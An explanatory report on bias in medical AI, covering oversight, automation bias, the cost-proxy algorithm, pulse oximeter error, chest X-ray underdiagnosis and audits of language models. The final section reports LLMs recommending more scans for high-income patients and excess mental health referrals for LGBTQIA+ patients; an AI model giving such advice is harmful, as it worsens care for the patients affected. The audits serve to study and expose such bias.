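# Bias in medical AI and whether human oversight can stop it from affecting patients

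## What a biased medical decision is and who is expected to catch it

Medical AI is software that uses data on earlier patients to estimate, classify or recommend something about a new one. Hospitals use it to rank patients by risk and to read scans, doctors ask it questions in ordinary language, and insurers use it when deciding what care to pay for. Its errors can affect some groups of patients more than others. The usual safeguard is a person, most often a clinician, who sees the output before it affects care and can reject it.

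Suppose two patients with the same illnesses, equally severe, attend the same clinic. A risk score ranks one high enough for a programme of extra nursing care and the other well below the cutoff. The doctor has about a minute to accept each score. The lower-ranked patient looks unwell, but the score is usually right and accepting it takes one click, so the doctor accepts it and the patient goes home without the extra care. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a US algorithm that made this kind of mistake with Black patients because it predicted healthcare costs instead of illness.

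Developers fitted a model to hospital records, and the model turned each new patient's details into an output, in this case a rank. The clinician could accept that output or override it, which means rejecting or changing it, and the final decision determined whether the patient was treated. A bias in the records can affect the patient's care unless the clinician stops it. A clinician can also add a bias by overriding good advice more often for some patients than for others.

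Medical AI systems produce different kinds of output. Risk scores combine several facts about a patient into a probability. SCORE2, a European score, estimates a person's chance of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Image readers look for disease in medical images. Google's ARDA, for example, checks retinal scans for diabetic eye damage. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text, answer medical questions in ordinary language. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, was still asking for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as LLMs (FDA, 2026). Coverage tools estimate how much more care a patient needs, and insurers rely on the estimate when they approve or refuse payment.

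An FDA glossary also sorts systems by how much they leave to people. Assistive AI only gives a human decision-maker information or suggestions, such as by marking a possible abnormality for a radiologist. Autonomous AI acts without a human decision-maker. It might identify normal X-rays and write the reports itself. Most real products are somewhere between the two.

### What counts as bias

Regulators do not all define bias the same way. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 described it as a tendency to produce "incorrect results in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way", according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). This definition covers any systematic error, whichever patients it affects. An FDA research programme uses an international standard that defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats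 some people or groups compared with others, according to the agency's *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bias for Enhancing Health Equity*. Under that definition, a difference in treatment counts as bias even when it is medically justified.

In this report, algorithmic bias means that a system's errors or recommendations are systematically worse for one group of patients than for another without a medical reason. This excludes random errors, such as those caused by a blurred scan or a mistyped blood result, because over many patients they favour no group. A systematic error is a mistake that a system repeats under the same condition, which may be unrelated to who the patient is. For example, an image reader might misread every scan from one model of scanner. That should be fixed, but it is algorithmic bias only if the scanner's patients differ from everyone else's, perhaps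 because the old machine is in the hospital that serves the poorer half of the city.

It is difficult to judge whether there is a medical reason to treat groups of patients differently, because different treatment can be right and identical treatment can be wrong. Researchers built a separate cardiovascular risk score for people with type 1 diabetes because general models underestimated their risk. Chakradeo and colleagues cite US research finding that breast screening would have to start ten years earlier for Black patients than for white patients to reach similar detection rates, so a single starting age serves Black patients worse.

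A harder case is a US calculator introduced in 2007 to estimate a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It gave lower estimates to African American and Hispanic women, and reliance on it steered non-white women disproportionately towards further caesareans. The gap in outcomes behind those estimates probably came from income, education and insurance. A difference between groups can be real in the data without being a medical reason to treat the next patient differently. The developers removed race from the calculator in 2021.

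### Two ways to be wrong

A system's false-negative rate is the share of people with a condition whom it misses. Its false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. In the invented example below, one system screens two groups in which the condition is equally common.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 100 |
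| Ill patients the tool flags | 90 | 70 |
| Ill patients the tool misses | 10 | 30 |
| False-negative rate | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 900 |
| Healthy patients the tool flags | 90 | 45 |
| Healthy patients the tool clears | 810 | 855 |
| False-positive rate | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 45 ÷ 900 = 5% |
| Correct answers overall | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% | 925 ÷ 1,000 = 92.5% |

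The tool misses three times as many ill patients in group B as in group A, but its overall accuracy is higher in group B because most patients are healthy and it raises fewer false alarms among the healthy patients in that group. A doctor who follows up only the flagged patients would also get the wrong impression that the tool works better for group B, because 70 of 115 flags (about 61%) are correct there, compared with 90 of 180 (half) in group A.

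Researchers have turned these rates into formal tests of fairness. Equalized odds requires a system to catch the same share of ill patients and have the same false-positive rate in every group. Equality of opportunity requires only that it catch the same share of ill patients. The tool in the table fails both tests. Which error matters more depends on the consequences. A missed heart attack can kill, but false alarms also do harm. Danish doctors compare the weight of unborn babies with Scandinavian growth curves, and Chakradeo and colleagues warn that this can mark a healthy baby of Southeast Asian descent as too small, which leads to extra tests and worries the parents.

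### Doctors without AI decide unequally too

Patients would receive unequal care even without the software. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2026), in *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders*, reviewed 38 studies of patient records, and in 33 of them men and women received significantly different treatment. The differences varied by disease. Women with atherosclerosis were less likely than men to receive lipid-lowering drugs, women with dementia were more likely than men to receive treatment, and studies of diabetes management found no difference. Thirteen of the 38 studies did not describe the patients' other illnesses, so some of the gaps may have medical reasons.

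Pain relief is similarly uneven. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* found that across 106,888 helicopter rescue missions, women received fewer and weaker painkillers than men despite similar pain assessments. *Unequal Relief* reports that among emergency patients with cardiac chest pain, men had higher odds of receiving morphine, while use of fentanyl, another strong opioid, did not differ.

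The evidence on racial bias in doctors' decisions conflicts. *A decade of studying implicit racial/ethnic bias in healthcare providers* (2018) covers 14 studies that used written cases or simulated patients to test whether clinicians with stronger unconscious racial bias treat patients differently. Six found a link and eight did not. All of this research concerns clinicians' judgement without AI. It provides a baseline because an AI system should be compared with the care that patients now get in the same setting, not with an imaginary doctor who has no biases.

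### The forms of oversight

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can question, change or stop its output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to assign this job deliberately. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that looks for bleeding on head scans. The hospital can require a radiologist to review every output before it affects care, which is known as having a clinician in the loop. It can also let the tool run while staff monitor it and have the power to intervene. In that case, a clinical safety officer follows the errors on a dashboard, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain patients or a clinical lead can suspend it. A third option is for a senior radiologist to audit recorded diagnoses afterwards, which protects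 later patients but comes too late for those already treated. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something to monitor across many decisions rather than within a single decision.

Much of the burden of catching biased decisions still falls on clinicians. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians shifting from producing diagnoses and drafts themselves to reviewing what AI produces, as the "final filter" before the patient. This depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, and AHRQ warns that they do not always do so.

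### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective oversight depends on four conditions, which are all necessary and together are enough. The overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The doctor with one minute per score could fall short on any of these.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome, which a button on the screen does not guarantee. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. If the nursing programme admits patients strictly by score, the doctor's objection does not change who is admitted.

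Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see when to act and how. Sometimes the clinician has information the system lacks. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) imagine an algorithm that clears a patient to go home for physiotherapy, although the patient cannot walk on level ground and lives in a flat up several flights of stairs. Anyone who has asked about the flat can catch that error. Catching a bias against a group is harder, because the doctor would have to know how the score ranks similar patients from other groups. Janhonen and colleagues also argue that if nobody could check a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, the tool has replaced the clinician's decision, even if the vendor sells it as decision support.

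Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion weakens it, and so does a monitoring job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, an overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and weighs other people's interests properly. A prejudiced overseer can use the power to override to make outcomes less fair. Even without prejudice, a clinician's need to clear a waiting room conflicts with the job of checking the software for unfairness, and someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand to avoid the paperwork.

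According to Sterz and colleagues, three of these conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk, so a doctor who lacks one of them is not morally responsible for failing to reduce it. Hospitals can still put that doctor's name on the decision. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of control, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, since a stop button may be enough on a factory floor and useless in a clinic. Two people could therefore apply their test to the same hospital and disagree.

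### Automation bias

Even a well-placed overseer may stop checking an AI's output carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can begin sensibly, when a system is nearly always right and a busy person turns to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, the person lets the checking lapse, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". Time pressure and heavy workloads make automation bias worse, as AHRQ notes, and those are often the reasons for bringing in the AI. Seeing the output first also makes people notice evidence that fits it more readily than evidence that doesn't.

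Expertise gives clinicians little protection against wrong AI advice. Janhonen and colleagues describe a randomised experiment from 2023 in which AI improved clinicians' diagnostic accuracy overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were associated with automation bias. Clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable, and in interviews they denied that the AI had misled them. The experiment measured the effect of wrong advice in general, not of advice that was worse for one group of patients. Sterz and colleagues point out that people can also make the opposite error and override outputs that were accurate or fair.

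### Evidence from invented patients

Much of the research on clinicians' judgement uses vignette studies, in which clinicians or models judge written or filmed cases instead of live patients. Researchers can change only the patient's ethnicity, or only the AI's advice, and keep the rest of the case the same, so any difference in the answers must come from that change. They can also give doctors deliberately bad advice without endangering anyone.

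But people behave differently once they guess an experiment's purpose. Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021), in *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, reviewed 21 such experiments on unequal care and rated ten as methodologically good. In one experiment, doctors' unconscious racial bias was strongly related to their decisions about clot-dissolving treatment for Black patients among doctors who did not know the study's aim, but the relationship was the opposite among those who did. In another, a competing task under time pressure changed the ethnic inequalities in doctors' prescribing, with different effects for male and female doctors.

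Doctors may therefore show less bias in a quiet room than in a busy clinic. *Pilot investigation into the influence of racial implicit bias* (Gonzalez, Deno and colleagues, 2026) tested 75 doctors in simulated consultations, using actors, time limits and interruptions to recreate the pressure of a clinic. It found no significant correlation between unconscious racial bias and the quality of clinical reasoning, but each comparison included only 25 to 33 doctors, too few to rule out a real effect.

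Doctors also do less with real patients than they say they would in hypothetical cases, according to *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*. The paper treats these hypothetical cases, called vignettes, as a good measure of what doctors know but a much weaker measure of what they do in practice. A doctor who spots a bad recommendation in a vignette may accept the same one in the clinic.

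## How bias gets into a medical algorithm

The US algorithm that ranked Black patients too low for extra nursing care was biased because of the quantity its developers chose to predict, even though they had left race out of the data. A model can also become biased through faulty measurements, wrong or missing records, or being used in a new hospital, all before a clinician sees any output.

### Cost in place of illness

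Developers train a model on past cases, each paired with an answer called the label. Often nobody recorded the answer that matters, so developers substitute something they can measure, called a proxy label. For example, no database holds a single number for how ill someone is, but insurers know to the dollar what each patient cost last year, so developers may use cost as a proxy for illness.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, each with a need of 10 on some scale, and full treatment costs $1,000 a year per point of need. The first patient gets full treatment, which costs $10,000. The second belongs to a group that receives only 70% of the care it needs, so treating the same illness costs $7,000. Even if a model predicts both costs perfectly, a programme that admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000 will accept the first patient and reject the second. Patients who get full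 treatment qualify at a need of 8, but those in the second patient's group qualify only at 11.4 (8,000 ÷ 700).

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in a widely used commercial product. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's costs. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its care programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

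At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Yet the score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The bias arose because spending reflected illness differently in the two groups. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the lower spending, such as poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Their data could not separate the effects of these factors.

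To estimate how many people the score had passed over, they ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the automatic cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (These are shares of the people selected, not of all Black patients.)

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

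| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who compared these models on ordinary measures of accuracy would see little reason not to use cost as the label, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The 26.7% figure is probably a better guide than the simulation to what changing the label can achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, whereas a real model has to predict them.

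Clinicians at this hospital also had a say in the decision for everyone referred to a doctor. The advice they got from the score was worse for one group, a situation most studies of oversight do not test. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each score level, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health within each level had been picked. Doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the bias, though they did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended.

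### Oxygen readings on darker skin

Even with a good label, a model depends on the instruments that supply its data. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much light is absorbed. It tends to read too high on darker skin. Researchers first reported this more than thirty years ago, but the covid-19 pandemic made it urgent because health services sent patients home with oximeters and told them to call for help if the reading fell.

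*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of pulse oximeter that England's National Health Service had supplied for home use. It compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with the standard test, which measures oxygen levels in arterial blood. The study measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies had used ethnicity as a stand-in.

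On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and even a small shift can move many readings above that threshold. When true oxygen was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. False alarms were less common on darker skin. The patients studied were on ventilators in hospital, so the exact rates may differ for people at home.

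The error becomes algorithmic bias when an AI model takes readings from these oximeters as an input, even though the oximeters themselves don't use AI. Suppose a model has learned, mostly from patients with light skin, that a reading of 95% means a patient is safe. It will apply the same rule to a dark-skinned patient whose reading is 95% but whose true level is 91%, and nothing in its calculations will look wrong. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, warns that the problem has implications for every model that uses oxygen saturation.

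Few studies have directly measured the effect on models. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* describes models that estimate the oxygen pressure in arterial blood from oximeter readings. The typical error of its neural network was about 5% larger for Black patients than for white patients. This gap is modest, the study had another main purpose, and the result does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

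*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) explains why telling a model the patient's race does not fully correct for biased oximeter readings. In data from US intensive care units, the errors for Black patients were both higher on average and more widely scattered. The model can subtract the average difference but cannot remove the scatter, so the same reading still carries less information about a Black patient. No detector of low oxygen that relies on these readings can perform identically in both groups, whether or not it includes race.

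How much this changes treatment is less clear. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but finds too little evidence for firm conclusions about unequal harm. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect on ventilator use. They estimated how Black patients' treatment would have changed if their oxygen measurements had followed the pattern of otherwise similar white patients, with everything else about their care unchanged. In two large intensive care databases, this change made little difference to whether patients went on a ventilator. It had a larger effect on how long they stayed on one, though the size of that effect differed between the databases.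 Clinicians made these decisions, so the result does not show how a model would use the same readings.

### Records of missed diagnoses

A model that reads medical images learns from images labeled with a diagnosis, which usually comes from a doctor's report. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, some ill patients in that group are recorded as healthy. A model trained on those records learns to label similar patients as healthy.

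In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections containing 707,626 chest X-rays from 129,819 patients. They then measured how often a model labelled an ill patient "no finding", which this report calls the false-negative rate for disease.

In the largest collection, the models missed illness more often in women, people under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The miss rate was often higher still for people who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher miss rate than white women.

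The same groups also had fewer false alarms, so the models erred towards calling these patients healthy. If the images had just been harder to read, the models should have made more errors of both kinds. This bias is especially dangerous if a hospital uses the model to decide whose scan a radiologist reads first.

Past underdiagnosis is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not prove it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues think the disparities probably originate in the data. They also suspect the software that turned written reports into labels, because nobody had checked its accuracy for each group. Errors in the labels can also distort the test results. If a radiologist missed a disease and the model misses it too, the record lists the patient as healthy and the model's answer counts as correct. The real gap could therefore be larger than the measured one.

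Newer models have this problem too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a large model that learned from images together with text. The model's rate of missed illness differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Part of this age gap may have a medical reason, since disease can be harder to see on a scan at some ages. That explanation is much less convincing for a gap between people with different insurance.

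### Too few examples of a group

Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its total errors across all the examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. In a set of 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, for example, 950 might show light skin and 50 dark skin. An adjustment that corrects 10 mistakes on light skin and adds 8 on dark skin reduces the total by 2, so training will favour it, even though it improves the results for only about 1% of the light-skin photographs and worsens them for 16% of the dark-skin photographs.

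Measured gaps in skin cancer detection fit this account. *Evaluating Machine Learning-based Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2024) compared two models across light and dark skin:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate, first model | 21% | 35% |
| False-negative rate, second model | 29% | 40% |
| False-positive rate, first model | 8% | 20% |
| False-positive rate, second model | 10% | 26% |

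Both kinds of error rose on dark skin, unlike in the chest X-ray models. One would expect this if the models had learned less about dark skin in general. The paper suggests skewed training data as a possible cause, since skin cancer is more common in people with light skin, but it did not test this by changing the data. Bad labels could also contribute. *From Algorithm to Bedside* points out that the dermatologists who label training images are less accurate on darker skin, and collecting more photographs would not help much if they were labeled incorrectly.

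A group's share of the data cannot by itself explain every gap. Images of women made up 48% of the largest X-ray collection, yet the models still missed more illness in women than in men. The smallest combined groups, such as women of one ethnicity, also did not consistently have the worst results.

Studies from 2025 found that the skin-tone problem persists in newer systems. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), dermatologists rated answers from SkinGPT-4, a model that combines images and text, on 300 cases. It did worse on darker skin, with differences of 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest tones across the qualities they rated. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) shows that the size of a gap also depends on how finely researchers divide people. With six skin-tone groups instead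 of three, the gap in detection rate grew from 26 to 35 percentage points in one model and also grew in the other two. A broad category such as "dark" can combine a group the model serves badly with one it serves better, and the average hides the difference.

Some studies exclude whole groups of patients. A 2025 study of vital signs in US intensive care excluded Asian American and Native American patients because it had only 177 and 84 of them, out of more than 10,000 patients. Other studies do not report whom they included. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* (Smiley, Reategui-Rivera and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies from one oncology journal and found that only five gave sociodemographic information about their participants. A hospital considering a model from one of the other four could not tell from the published study whether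 the model was trained on data from patients like its own.

### Shortcuts, and models that can infer race

A model learns to use whatever predicts the label, including features unrelated to disease, which are called shortcuts. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. A model may learn to recognise that machine's images and label those patients ill, which gives the wrong answer when staff use the machine on a healthy person. Race could also become a shortcut if the training data recorded a disease more often in one racial group.

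Models can learn to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, as Banerjee, Gichoya and colleagues showed in work published in 2022 using several types of image, including chest scans. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, a review that describes the work, reports that the models could still predict race from images from outside sources. They could do so even when the researchers degraded the images so badly that human experts could no longer recognise them as medical. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain the results.

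Models can infer race to some extent from vital signs as well as from images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, gave models only the heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation of intensive care patients matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model had an AUC of 0.74 for telling Black from white patients. Given one random patient from each group, it would rank the pair correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

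Oximeter readings were the most informative input. The AUC was 0.72 with finger-clip oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate. It fell to 0.60 when oxygen levels from an arterial line replaced the oximeter readings. Much of the racial information in the oxygen data therefore seems to come from the oximeter.

Both teams trained their models to predict race, so their results don't show that medical AI discriminates. A model trained to find pneumonia might not use the same information, or might use it without making worse decisions for anyone. Two models could predict race equally well while one misses 10% of pneumonia cases in every group and the other misses 10% in one group and 20% in another. Only the second has an algorithmic bias, and detecting it requires comparing errors between groups.

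The findings weaken the common assurance that a model cannot treat racial groups differently if its developers delete the race column. They also weaken the assurance that a careful radiologist would notice if it did. People cannot see race in these images, so a radiologist who examines a scan cannot tell whether the model relied on it.

### Race written into the formula

Other tools use race explicitly. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, along with the patient's age and sex, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The older equation also raised the estimate for patients recorded as Black, so their kidneys appeared healthier than those of other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

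Suppose such a term raises a Black patient's estimate by 16%, and a clinic refers patients to a specialist when the estimate falls below 20. Two patients have identical test results, and both would score 18 without the term. The clinic refers the patient recorded as white, but the Black patient's estimate rises to 20.9, so that patient is not referred. In this example, the term delays the Black patient's care at every hospital that uses the formula.

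Like the kidney equation, lung function tests and obstetric calculators, such as the one for vaginal birth after a caesarean, have included race terms. *From Algorithm to Bedside* argues that in many cases these tools have systematically disadvantaged Black patients. Several specialties are now reconsidering these terms. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes growing scrutiny of race as a predictor in clinical models more generally.

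This kind of bias is the easiest to find, because anyone can read the formula, but it is harder to decide what to do about it. Race terms are usually defended as corrections for real differences between group averages. If so, removing them could make some estimates less accurate. But a patient with one Black and one white parent gets either the whole adjustment or none of it, depending on which race is entered in the record. Leaving race out does not guarantee equal treatment either, as the cost-based algorithm showed.

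### A new hospital, a different population

A model can also become biased without anyone changing it. At a hospital whose patients see their doctors regularly, a missing blood test usually means the doctor saw no reason to order one, so a model trained there can learn to treat a missing test as a sign of good health. If a second hospital buys the model, and many of its poorer patients are missing tests because they could not get an appointment, the model will score those patients as healthy.

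The chest X-ray research shows that results can vary with the source of the data. In two of the three collections, the models missed illness most often in women and younger people. In the third, from the US National Institutes of Health, whose hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its scientists are studying, they missed it most often in men and people over 80. The result for people over 80 is uncertain because it rests on only 37 test images with the relevant label. Still, a hospital cannot assume that a model will do worst on the same groups of patients as it did elsewhere.

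Intensive care scores have a related problem. The SOFA score rates how badly a patient's organs are failing, and doctors use it to estimate the risk of death. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined 95,549 intensive care patients and found that Black patients died less often than white patients with equivalent scores, so the score overestimated their risk. When there are not enough beds or ventilators, US crisis plans can use the score to ration care, and the overestimate was associated with lower priority for Black patients. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a larger study, of 166,751 patients, in which SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths among both Black and Hispanic patients.

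Neither study establishes why. One possible cause is a change of population, but researchers could confirm this only by showing that the scores had worked equally well for each group in the hospitals where they were developed.

### When outputs become training data

Once a model is in use, its outputs can influence the data that train its successor. Labelling medical images is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have an AI system suggest a label and ask a person to confirm it. If people tend to defer to the suggestions, the old model's mistakes could enter the new training data as human-confirmed labels.

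*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) offers evidence for the first half of that loop. In a crossover experiment, 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI assistant trained on labels from a public repository. In the assisted session, the students had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's.

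AI help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the repository's labels. One radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the 50 images without seeing those labels, and put 23 in an uncertain middle grade. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the new grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI help, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

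Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 uncertain images. On those, seeing the AI's answer moved students towards the repository's label 116 times and away from it 26 times. The AI led students to agree with the labels it was trained on, in the cases where those labels were most doubtful. The new grades were also open to dispute, since the three readers often disagreed before they met to settle their differences.

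The experiment did not train a new model on the students' answers, so it does not show that errors pass from one model to the next. It also measured the effect of imperfect advice in general and did not compare groups of patients. The implication for algorithmic bias is therefore an inference. If a repository under-records disease in one group, this kind of assistance could carry the error into the next set of labels, and this would look like an improvement when tested against the old labels.

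Clinicians' overrides could also become training data. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for chronic disease management. When a doctor overrides a recommendation, the system would record a preference for the doctor's choice and learn from it, much as developers train chatbots on people's ratings. The paper, from the company Altitude, describes a framework and has no results yet.

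It also describes how the idea can go wrong. Suppose a system correctly recommends a heart failure drug, but 35 of 50 primary care doctors override it because they have never started a patient on that drug and don't trust themselves to do it safely. A simple learning system would count the overrides as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They propose estimating each clinician's skill along with the quality of the advice, so that an override from lack of confidence counts differently from one based on a worrying blood test. Acceptances need similar care, because a clinician who agrees with 95% of recommendations may not be evaluating any of them.

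Their concern is clinicians' skill, not patients' race or sex, but the same mechanism could spread a bias between groups. If doctors reject a painkiller recommendation more often for women than for equally ill men, a model that learns from those rejections will start recommending less pain relief for women. Doctors who accept the new advice would then add to the data supporting it.

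## Bias in language models that give medical advice

The developers of a risk score choose its inputs, so they can at least leave race out. An LLM reads ordinary text, and a doctor's note may mention a patient's race, income or sexuality anywhere, or only hint at it through a name. Researchers therefore test a model by giving it the same case with only these details changed and comparing its advice.

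### How a counterfactual audit works

A counterfactual audit starts with a fixed medical case, ideally one in which the patient's identity should hardly matter. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese LLMs, used 19 cases of complaints such as chest pain, headache and cough. The researchers varied only the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, with two options for each, which made 32 versions of every case. They ran each version 25 times and collected the diagnoses, tests and treatments that the models suggested.

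Audits need to repeat each question because an LLM can answer it differently each time. Suppose changing a patient from white to Black changes a model's answer in 12% of cases, but asking about the same white patient twice changes it in 10%. Most of the apparent effect of race is then noise. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call this background rate the noise floor and note that few audits report it. They cite a study in which one LLM agent changed its decision in 8.7% of identical re-runs, and in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. Some researchers instead use settings meant to remove randomness from the model's output, as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes, but the answers can still vary.

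The direction of the changes also matters. If changing the patient's race alters 100 answers, 50 in favour of each group, the model is unreliable but does not give either group worse advice overall.

Results can also depend on how the model is told who the patient is. Nearly all audits state the patient's race outright, which may produce an unusually careful answer because developers train models to be cautious about race. A name is a subtler cue, but any single name may have associations of its own, so Young and Matthews used two names for each group.

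Some differences in a model's advice have a medical reason. For example, a young woman with abdominal pain may be pregnant. When sex affects how likely a disease is, researchers can compare the model's output with real disease rates. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* did this for 15 conditions. About half of real heart failure patients are men, but 90% of the fictional ones GPT-4 generated were men. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 93% of the conditions, and the later GPT-4o did so in 73%.

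Differences in advice based on social circumstances are harder to judge. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient to hospital with an illness that other patients could recover from at home, but it is hard to think of a medical reason to give a scan to a richer patient and not to a poorer one with the same symptoms.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

In April 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published an audit of nine LLMs in Nature Medicine, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They gave the models 1,000 emergency department cases, 500 real and 500 synthetic, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. Each case came in 32 versions, 31 with different patient identities and one control. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs about how urgently to see the patient, which tests to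 order, what treatment to give and whether to arrange a mental health assessment.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), from the medical school where the team worked, says that the models "occasionally" changed their decisions depending on the patient's background. Models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. They also more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment.

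The largest reported difference was in mental health. According to TechTarget, some LGBTQIA+ groups were recommended for mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later review, gives the same figure but says the comparison was with other groups. The two comparisons could imply different referral rates. If doctors would refer 5% of these patients, six times the indicated rate is 30%, but six times the rate for other groups could be much higher if the model also referred too many people in those groups.

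According to the review, the patterns appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them. Not every difference was clearly a disadvantage. Faster care helps a patient whose heart attack is easy to miss, but an unnecessary invasive procedure only adds risk. The audit measured bias between groups in the models' output but did not test whether a clinician would have noticed or followed the biased advice.

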